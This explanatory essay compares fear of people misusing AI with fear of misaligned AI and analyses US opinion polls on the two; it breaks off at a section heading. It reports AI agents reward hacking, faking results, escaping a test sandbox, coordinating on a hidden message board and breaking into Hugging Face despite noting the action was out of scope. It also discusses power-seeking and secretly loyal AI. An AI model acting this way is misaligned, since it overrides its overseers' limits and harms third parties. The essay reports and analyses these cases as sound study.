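# Fear of bad people with AI, fear of the AI itself, and the argument for building a good AI first

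## What is the difference between fearing the people who use AI and fearing the AI itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm because a person uses it to do harm, or because the system behaves in a way that nobody wanted. A fraudster might use a chatbot that works perfectly to write ten thousand convincing letters, whereas a trading program might drain the account of the firm running it without anyone intending harm. Many people worry about both, but more Americans fear the human users than fear AI systems acting on their own.

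Researchers call the fraudster's kind of harm *misuse*, meaning that a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose and the system does what that person wants. A *bad actor* is a person, group or state that would use AI in this way. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. The danger of misuse depends heavily on who has the system, but giving it to well-meaning people helps against misalignment only if they can steer it.

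### Misuse, accident and structure

By the late 2010s, analysts commonly sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, kept both categories but argued that the two left out a good deal. In their account, misuse risk covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones such as faking video to disrupt politics. Accident risk covers harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. Their standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

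They added a further category, *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people act. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war.

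Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. The misuse would not happen if the criminal lacked the motive or access, and the accident might not happen if the engineer had more patience or skill. With a structural risk, the danger stays about the same whichever person's behaviour changes.

Real cases rarely fit so neatly into one category. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash looked like a technical accident, but much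 of the cause lay in the incentives the engineers faced.

"Accident" is also too broad a word here, since it covers both a system that blunders and one that works competently towards the wrong end. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy. They call it a mistake when the system does not know that its output will do harm, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly goes against what its developer intended, though they acknowledge that they read "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases that a system has picked up in training.

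The difference between mistakes and misalignment matters to engineers. Ordinary testing catches mistakes in AI much as it does in other machines. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and propose treating the AI as an insider the organisation does not trust.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 stays closer to the older scheme. According to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute, it sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes both ordinary unreliability and *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

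### How a trained system comes to pursue the wrong thing

A machine can end up with the wrong aim through ordinary training. Programmers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it by letting it try things while an automatic process strengthens whatever scores well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites a well-known example from about a decade earlier, a boat-racing game.

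1. The designers want a boat that finishes the race.
2. The training process has no access to that wish. It works on a number, so the designers let the boat earn points for hitting targets.
3. The boat tries many manoeuvres, most of them useless, and training makes the ones that earned points more likely next time.
4. At some stage the boat turns round and hits the same targets again. This earns more than heading for the finish, so training strengthens it.
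5. The designers end up with a boat that collects the same targets over and over and never completes the course.

The score diverged from what people wanted, and training reinforced whatever raised the score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it has also happened outside games. OpenAI describes an *AI agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, with tools and little supervision) whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent used a flaw in the testing interface to get at the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it had questioned whether this was allowed before going ahead. OpenAI found that such elaborate cheating became more frequent during one training run, and that training then reinforced it.

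A boat going round in circles is harmless, so we need a further argument for why a wrong aim might be dangerous. The usual one is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as resources, access and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. A capable enough system might therefore seek power over people even if its final goal had nothing to do with them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this argument against two objections. The philosopher Sharadin has objected that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Other critics expect trained systems to act on many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, rather than pursue a single goal without limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does seem to serve many open-ended goals better than moderate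 power, that a system far superior to humans should be able to gain power easily, and that a system able to plan should recognise that power is useful even if it runs on habits. They claim only that the argument is credible, which seems about the right level of confidence, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### Four cases

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI system *aligned*, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is bad. So whether a powerful AI's builder means well and whether the AI does what its builder intends are separate questions.

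| | The AI does what its builder intends | The AI does not do what its builder intends |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder means well** | The builder's good plan goes ahead. Others may still steal the system or misuse it. | Misalignment. The good plan fails, and the result depends on what the AI pursues instead. |
| **The builder means ill** | Misuse by the builder. The harmful plan goes ahead, with a very capable helper. | Misalignment. The harmful plan fails, and the result depends on what the AI pursues instead. |

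The entries on the right are nearly the same because a builder's intentions affect the world through what the system does. If the system does what the builder wants, it matters a lot whether the builder is kind or cruel. But if the system's aims come from some quirk of training, the builder's wishes don't affect the outcome. For example, a kind builder and a cruel one who used the boat's scoring rule would both get a boat that never finishes the race.

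Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same point from the perspective of the person misusing the AI. A would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan with an AI he cannot control, so a catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse requires an AI aligned well enough to serve him. If the AI is powerful and misaligned, his plan fails, but everyone, including him, has to live with whatever the AI pursues instead.

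This is a simplification. Real systems obey to a degree, and misuse requires only enough obedience for the task. Good intentions may also matter during development, because a well-meaning builder might test for longer, or stop when a test goes badly, and so be more likely to end up with a system that does as intended. But this benefit comes from caution and skill, and a well-meaning builder in a hurry may have no more of either than anyone else. Builders and users are also usually different people, so a well-meaning company can sell an obedient system to a customer who doesn't share its good intentions.

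### One attack that people directed, and one that nobody ordered

That last situation arose in September 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that its investigators found attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) gives the group's designation as GTG-1002.

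Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. But people chose the targets, and they had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work because Anthropic had trained it to avoid harmful tasks. All of this rests on one company's account of the abuse of its own product. The account does include details that make Claude look less impressive, such as that it sometimes invented login credentials or presented public information as a secret it had extracted.

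In July 2026, AI agents with no spies behind them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and most of what followed came from those tasks. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment, found a way to leave messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days.

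OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators had six days on the premises. They say that their data was missing some activity and that they had to use often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis, so the general account is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

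Accounts of what the agents wanted have changed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so intent on solving the test that they went to Hugging Face for the solutions. METR's later reading is that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Like the player in the boat race, these far more capable agents pursued points instead of the skill the test was meant to measure.

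Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the assignment but continued anyway. One agent paused over this concern, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part. OpenAI calls the episode a warning that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Humans may still have been at fault. OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that no such monitoring was running on these tests. Similarly, the Uber car had an emergency brake, but it was switched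 off. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents worked for long stretches with little or no human input. Fearing autonomous AI is not quite the same as fearing misaligned AI, because GTG-1002 used a highly autonomous system and it was still misuse. The two events differ in where the aim came from. The spies supplied the aim of the espionage campaign, which would not have happened without them. At OpenAI, no malicious person was involved, and the attack happened even though the builder wanted an honest test result.

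### Where the line blurs

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) challenges this distinction with the example of Bob, a businessman who is thinking of buying an AI that plans business strategy. The AI will determine whether his firm thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys it without hesitating, much as firms keep using petrol vehicles even when their staff expect climate change to be a catastrophe. Eventually the AI systems use all the resources of the universe to keep many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful, and the future is worthless.

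Grace asks who was responsible for this outcome. The strange values that prevailed belonged to the AI systems, which points to misalignment. But Bob saw it coming and preferred his thriving business, which sounds to her like misuse. For the lawmakers or the system's makers, who let Bob decide, it may have been an accident. She concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's values, and that an economy could quite naturally reach it.

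The example is good, but it arguably stretches the word "misuse", because Bob has no harmful purpose. Like most buyers of most things, he is indifferent to people who will live centuries after him. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category, which is missing from Grace's list, fits him better, because if Bob alone changed his mind, his competitors would still buy the system and little would change. Grace's more general point, that a bad outcome can result from several parties' choices at once, still holds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own categories, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

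Leaders who use AI to seize power make the two fears harder to separate in another way. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects that build *frontier AI* (the most capable general AI systems at a given time). So the bad actor may well be the AI's builder or the builder's own government.

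Their central worry is that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that did their work and obeyed a single leader would remove that check. A leader might also keep the strongest systems for private use, and so plan, design weapons and hack better than anyone who might resist. Or the leader might have the systems built with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the law and the public while working for one person, and pass that loyalty on to the next generation of systems they help design.

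A secretly loyal AI does not fit into any of the four cases, because they assume a builder with one set of intentions, and the people in an organisation have different ones. The AI obeys its leader perfectly, so from the leader's side the coup is misuse. For the company's other engineers, its board and the army that bought the system, the AI is misaligned, because it is pursuing a hidden aim that they never intended. Misuse can also make misalignment more dangerous. A leader who has replaced human soldiers with AI has also removed the people who could have stopped the AI if it turned out to have aims of its own.

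Despite these complications, many people still mainly fear the simple case, in which someone with bad intentions builds an AI that obeys them. That fear leads naturally to the *build-it-first argument*, which is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument is that someone is going to build very powerful AI, and whoever builds it first will have a large say in what happens to everyone else, so a well-meaning group should build it before an ill-meaning one does. The argument often comes with *race framing*, which describes AI development as a contest that one company or country must win.

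## Which does the public fear more?

The argument for building a good AI first begins with a fear of bad people with AI. When pollsters ask Americans to weigh this fear against fear of the AI itself, the fear of people is more common. But most Americans report some of both, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

### When people have to choose

The most direct test comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American adults released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Humans were the greater concern for 52 per cent and agents for 33 per cent. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity. Among those who picked a side, about 61 per cent picked humans.

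Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Al-Ahed is a partisan outlet, but the figures are plausible when compared with Quinnipiac's AI poll in March. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a sample of 1,397 and a margin of 3.3 points for that poll, and a slightly smaller sample should have a slightly larger margin. The margin on the gap between two answers is wider than on either answer, roughly six points here, so a 19-point lead is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

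This was a *forced-choice question*, which makes people pick one of the answers offered. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the result that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. But a forced choice shows only how many people picked each answer, not how much more they fear one danger than the other. Someone who dreads both dangers and finds the human one slightly worse counts the same as someone who thinks rogue AI is nonsense.

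Many people seem to fear both. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned), and 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI. The two figures add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of adults must worry that AI could threaten human survival and still worry more about the people who use it.

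The wording is also somewhat ambiguous. An autonomous agent may still be serving a person's aim, as in the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, so a respondent thinking of that case could reasonably have given either answer. And a person whose main worry is a fraudster with a cloned voice may not think of that as harm "to humanity", the phrase used in the question. If anything, this should have reduced the number who chose the humans.

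The news at the time probably also made respondents more likely to choose the agents. Quinnipiac conducted its poll after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of respondents had been following the AI companies' own calls for slower development and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Even so, many more of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the human users than the agents.

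### When people rate each fear separately

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey that asked about each fear separately, so respondents could worry about both. YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. This supports Quinnipiac's result, since the order was the same without anyone having to rank the two dangers.

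Other polls ask about only one of the fears, or about a disaster without specifying how it would happen, so their results are much harder to compare. Quinnipiac, for example, found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

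These results are mostly compatible. People can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen without calling it a high risk, and the 37 per cent in the Public First poll who saw at least a significant risk are close to the 33 per cent in the ABC poll. But a campaigner could quote 73 per cent and a sceptic 33 per cent, both from real polls. Comparing either figure with one for misuse from a different survey wouldn't show which fear is bigger.

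A second problem is that a question may not separate the two fears, as in the ABC poll. The most widely shared worry in that poll was AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73 per cent called a high risk. Those respondents could have feared the criminals and spies who use AI to hack, but after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, they could equally have feared the AI itself.

Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) contains an even clearer case. The campaign group asked 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. Someone who said yes may have imagined a terrorist using a chatbot, or a chatbot threatening its own user. The word "used" suggests misuse by people,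 but in the blackmail example the user is the victim.

Polls had found very high levels of worry about specific kinds of misuse well before 2026. In March 2025, CBS News (2025) found that half of respondents were very concerned about AI "being used to create false or misleading information, pictures and videos", and another 38 per cent were somewhat concerned. That August, 77 per cent of 4,446 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos, more than the 71 per cent who worried about permanent job losses, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). So the fear of what people will do with AI doesn't depend on the events of 2026. These polls can't rank the two fears, though, because they had no matching question about an AI acting on its own.

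In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI on the same scale, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned) (Travis M., *Study Report*). The concerns appeared one at a time and in random order, so none gained an advantage by always coming first.

The three concerns with the highest averages were all things that people do with AI: misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth, the concentration of power fifth and autonomous weapons sixth. The highest-ranked concern about AI itself, that people would hand over more and more control to it, came seventh. Superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth.

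The confidence intervals for the top three concerns (the ranges that probably contain the true averages) didn't overlap with those for the bottom 12, so their lead over those concerns is solid. Further down the list, many neighbouring concerns had overlapping intervals, so the order of, say, the ninth and eleventh concerns is uncertain. The study had only 403 participants, recruited through Clearer Thinking's own online platform, so it is better evidence of how concerns compare within that group than of the exact level of worry in the country.

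Neither of the two concerns about AI itself matches misalignment very well. Travis M. illustrated the handover of control with software that picks advertisements and recommends videos, where people gradually give up decisions without any AI seizing control. The longer description of superintelligence includes a simple form of the instrumental convergence argument, in which an AI resists being stopped. But it also includes the possibility that one person could control the world by controlling a superintelligence, so a participant who gave superintelligence a 4 could have been afraid of that person.

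Even the lower-ranked concerns, including superintelligence, averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", except for the suffering of AI systems themselves. People who worried more about one risk, such as scams, generally worried more about others, such as superintelligence. The correlation between pairs of concerns averaged 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. The public doesn't seem to divide into people who fear criminals and people who fear machines.

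### When people answer in their own words

Every question so far suggested the danger to people before asking about it. An *open-ended question* avoids this by letting people answer in their own words. Researchers then sort the answers into categories. Fear of misuse looks much smaller on this kind of question.

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* draws on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, 57 per cent of whom rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked that group for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27 per cent of them, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 per cent named damage to accurate information, 17 per cent named concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent named the use of AI for crime and other nefarious purposes.

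These percentages apply to the 57 per cent who saw high risks. As shares of all adults, they come to about 10 per cent for control and 6 per cent for nefarious use. This ranking appears to be the reverse of Quinnipiac's.

This isn't a straightforward reversal, though, because the categories don't match the two fears. Pew illustrates the control category with a man in his sixties who expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He is complaining about legislators rather than an AI with aims of its own, and some unknown part of the 10 per cent must be people like him.

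Fear of misuse is probably spread over two of Pew's categories, nefarious uses and accurate information, because much of the worry about accurate information is about people who spread falsehoods on purpose. Counting both categories entirely as misuse would bring the total to as much as 29 per cent of those who saw high risks, or about one adult in six, well ahead of control. That total is too high, since AI can also distort information without anyone intending it, but the ranking still depends on how Pew's researchers defined the categories.

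Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (August 2025) sorts people's reasons for considering AI unsafe differently. It has one category for malicious use by bad actors, another for a lack of control and regulation, and a third for AI becoming autonomous, which it also calls the "Terminator scenario". These categories suit our purposes better because people who want stricter laws are no longer grouped with people who fear a machine uprising. Civiqs discusses malicious use second and the Terminator scenario seventh, but the order of headings is weak evidence of how many people gave each answer. It also has separate categories for misinformation and for deepfakes and identity fraud, so here too the fear of misuse is split across several categories.

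The polling company YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations with Americans. More of them brought up misuse and harm than brought up AI's social impact, and misuse was the most emotionally charged topic. YouGov takes this as a sign of a somewhat widespread belief that bad actors could turn AI against the public. However, its misuse and harm category also includes AI that enables self-harm, where the user is the one harmed.

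In Britain, YouGov similarly found that 32 per cent of interviewees raised misuse and online harms such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, while 26 per cent raised ethics, fairness and social impact. In both countries, more people raised misuse, but social impact received more mentions in total, so the ranking depends on whether people or mentions are counted. The British interviews suggest that Americans aren't alone in worrying about bad actors, but they didn't compare that worry with fear of the AI itself, and they didn't cover Asia or the rest of Europe.

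### Why the format changes the ranking

Five of these surveys cover both fears in some form.

| Survey | Sample | Task | Harm by people using AI | Harm by the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Choose the greater concern | 52% | 33% |
| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, September 2026 | Say whether each is a worry | A majority, and the larger one | A majority |
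| Travis M. | 403 US participants, October 2025 | Rate 16 concerns from 0 to 4 | Misinformation 1st, scams 2nd, authoritarian control 3rd | Handing over control 7th, superintelligence 13th |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Give the main reason for rating AI's risks high | Nefarious use: about 6% of all adults | Ability to control AI, including slow regulation: about 10% of all adults |
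| Civiqs | August 2025 | Explain why AI is unsafe | Malicious use has its own category | Autonomous AI has its own category |

The same opinions can produce opposite results in a forced choice and a set of ratings. Suppose ten people rate both dangers from 0 to 4. Six give misuse a 3 and rogue AI a 2, and the other four give misuse a 1 and rogue AI a 4. If each person picks the danger they rated higher, misuse wins a forced choice six to four, but rogue AI has the higher average rating, 2.8 to 2.2.

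- If a pollster makes them choose, misuse wins by six to four.
- If the pollster averages their ratings, rogue AI wins by 2.8 to 2.2.
- If the pollster counts everyone who gave at least a 2 as worried, all ten worry about rogue AI and only six about misuse.

In a forced choice, the strength of the four people's feelings doesn't count, while in an average it can outweigh a majority. Neither method is wrong. A politician who wants to know what most voters put first needs the forced choice, while a researcher who wants to know how much fear there is in total needs the average.

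This apparently didn't happen in the real surveys. The CBS ratings, the Clearer Thinking averages and Quinnipiac's forced choice all showed more fear of misuse than of the AI itself. Since the three methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone.

Open-ended answers depend on what comes to mind first, and on having room for only one main reason. In March 2025, 88 per cent of adults told CBS News that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI-made falsehoods. In June, only about 10 per cent of all adults told Pew that their main reason was damage to accurate information. The worry is unlikely to have collapsed in three months. Someone who says they are quite concerned about fake videos when asked may still think first of children who no longer learn to write. Pew also left out the reasons of the 26 per cent who rated the risks as medium,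 some of whom presumably worry about criminals too.

So a small share in an open-ended survey means that few people think of the fear first, not that few people hold it. Most Americans don't seem to think first of either bad actors or rogue AI. A comparison of the two, like Quinnipiac's, may therefore record a judgement that many respondents had never made before the interviewer asked.

The amount of detail in a question seems to matter less. Clearer Thinking gave half its participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other half a longer description with examples. The average rating was only 0.14 points higher with the longer version, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views, or been so worried that their ratings had little room to rise. It seems unlikely that superintelligence ranked low merely because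 nobody had explained it, though this comparison combines all 16 concerns and might hide a larger effect on one of them.

### Which people the public has in mind

The word "humans" in Quinnipiac's question covers everyone from a teenager making fake pictures to a head of state. Surveys that name specific culprits suggest that the public fears powerful people as well as criminals. In the Clearer Thinking study, authoritarian control ranked just behind scams, and concentration of power among the owners of advanced AI ranked fifth. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* also reports that a large share of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

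The public doesn't much trust the companies that build AI either. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in these companies' leaders, while 3 per cent had a lot. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People can distrust a company without believing that it will attack anyone, and a careless company might produce the rogue AI that other respondents fear. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the 52 per cent fear outsiders but trust AI companies at home.

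Worry about misuse seems to be spread quite evenly across the public. Clearer Thinking looked for links between each concern and traits such as age, education, income and politics, and found none worth reporting for misinformation, scams or authoritarian control. People who described themselves as spiritual were somewhat more concerned about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20. Women were slightly more concerned about AI overall, but all the traits together explained only 8 per cent of the differences between people.

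Overall concern did not vary with politics in that study, but there are signs of a partisan gap a year later. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking.

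The gap may be smaller than these figures imply. In the Public First poll, 17 per cent of people on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views of AI didn't closely follow age or party. People on both sides also want AI controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

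### Before and after the summer of 2026

In the clearest series of polls, general fear of AI rose before the Hugging Face intrusion and barely changed after it. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September, after the intrusion and the warnings that followed it, 53 per cent said so.

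Greater familiarity probably doesn't explain the earlier rise. In the same two polls, the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47 to 45 per cent (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In September, 39 per cent thought so, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share yet. The September poll included 1,277 people, so a three-point change could easily be chance. Both polls came after the July intrusion, so the change between them can't measure its immediate effect.

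A question about daily life may be a poor way to detect a reaction to rogue agents. Few people expect an agent that escapes from a test to affect them personally, so someone could become much more afraid of such agents without changing their mind about whether AI will make their own day better or worse. Neither series includes a question about where the harm would come from, so these figures can't show whether the summer made people more afraid of autonomous AI and less afraid of the people who use it, or the other way round.

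## Why do people fear the user more than the machine, and do researchers agree?

When Quinnipiac made Americans choose which they feared more, 52 per cent chose people who use AI and 33 per cent chose AI agents, but the results don't include their reasons. There are at least five plausible explanations. People may know scams and fakes from experience, think of AI as a tool, look for someone to blame, or take their fears from news and film. They may also be right that people using AI have done more harm so far than the AI itself. The evidence for all five is indirect, because researchers have mostly measured the suspected cause in one group while pollsters measured the fear in another.

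### Familiarity with scams and fakes

Most people have probably received a fraudulent message or seen a faked picture, but very few have encountered an AI with aims of its own. If people's fears depend on their experience, we would expect them to fear swindlers more than the AI itself.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested something close to this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). In August 2025 they gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 everyday situations involving an imaginary chatbot. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks the chatbot for recipes. Some participants read only the situation and said what might go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong (in this case, the recipe contained a cereal with nuts in it) and judged how likely such a thing was in real life.

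Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named things that users see on the screen. About 27 per cent of their answers mentioned invented information, 28 per cent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and few mentioned malicious use. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they have experienced directly.

That supports the idea that experience shapes worry, but it doesn't fit well with the version about scams. If people knew scams best, they should have mentioned malicious use more often. The study's design may explain why they didn't. In most of the situations, participants had to imagine themselves as the user, and few people picture themselves as the criminal. Also, 85 per cent of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew survey, so they had unusually long experience of chatbots' ordinary mistakes.

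The participants who read about a failure responded differently, generally rating failures in how people use AI, such as a writer using it to produce convincing false news, as more likely than other kinds. So people may not think of misuse unprompted, yet find it very likely once somebody mentions it. The opinion polls show much the same pattern. Respondents seldom raise misuse in open-ended answers but often cite it when the pollster names it.

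The familiarity explanation has therefore been partly tested, with mixed results. A better test would ask people whom fraudsters have targeted using AI, and similar people who have not been targeted, whether they fear bad people with AI more than the AI itself.

### A tool or an agent

People who think of AI as a tool may fear the person using it rather than the AI itself, because they don't expect a tool, such as a crowbar, to do harm by itself.

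Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, studied how Americans picture AI by asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 common types, including the tool, the brain, the god and the thief.

They also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI seem, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is much more natural than "it is a teacher". By this measure, AI came to seem 34 per cent more human-like over the period. It also came to seem 41 per cent warmer, meaning friendlier and better intentioned.

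This is a problem for the tool explanation. If people fear the user because AI seems like an object, they should begin to fear AI itself as it comes to seem more like a person. But in these metaphors, AI became friendlier as it became more human-like. The metaphors and the impressions behind them explained roughly a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Human-likeness and warmth were among the best predictors, and the thief was the only metaphor that Cheng and colleagues singled out as linked to less trust. People can stop thinking of AI as a tool without becoming afraid of it, because a friend is also an agent.

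The tool explanation could still be right despite this difficulty. Trusting a chatbot with an email is very different from trusting a very capable system not to seize power, and the participants were describing how AI works rather than what it might do. Metaphors can also change people's opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a beast. An equivalent experiment would describe AI to some people as a tool and to others as an agent, then ask both groups whether they worried more about bad people using AI or about the AI itself. Researchers have measured how people picture AI but not whether that determines which danger they fear more, so the tool explanation remains a conjecture.

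### Someone to blame

When harm occurs, people tend to look for a person who intended it or should have prevented it. An AI system is an unsatisfying culprit because nobody can shame or imprison it. People may find it easier to imagine harm caused by a bad actor, because that person has a motive and can be punished.

Li and colleagues cite a study by Lima and co-authors, which found that when an algorithm did harm, people overwhelmingly blamed its developers or users rather than the machine. But blaming developers is different from fearing people who would use AI to do harm. A habit of looking for a responsible human could make people angry at a careless company just as easily as it could make them afraid of a terrorist.

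When Li and colleagues' participants said who should deal with the harms of AI, 49 per cent mentioned governments and regulators, 47 per cent mentioned AI companies and only 12 per cent mentioned users. One participant chose the companies because "They built it." Li and colleagues also cite a study by David and co-authors, which found that Americans gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations, so the pattern depends on how researchers ask.

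Fear also differs from blame in that it comes before the harm. Someone might blame OpenAI entirely for the Hugging Face intrusion and be more afraid of its agents for that reason. The idea that blame shapes which danger people fear is still a conjecture.

### News and film

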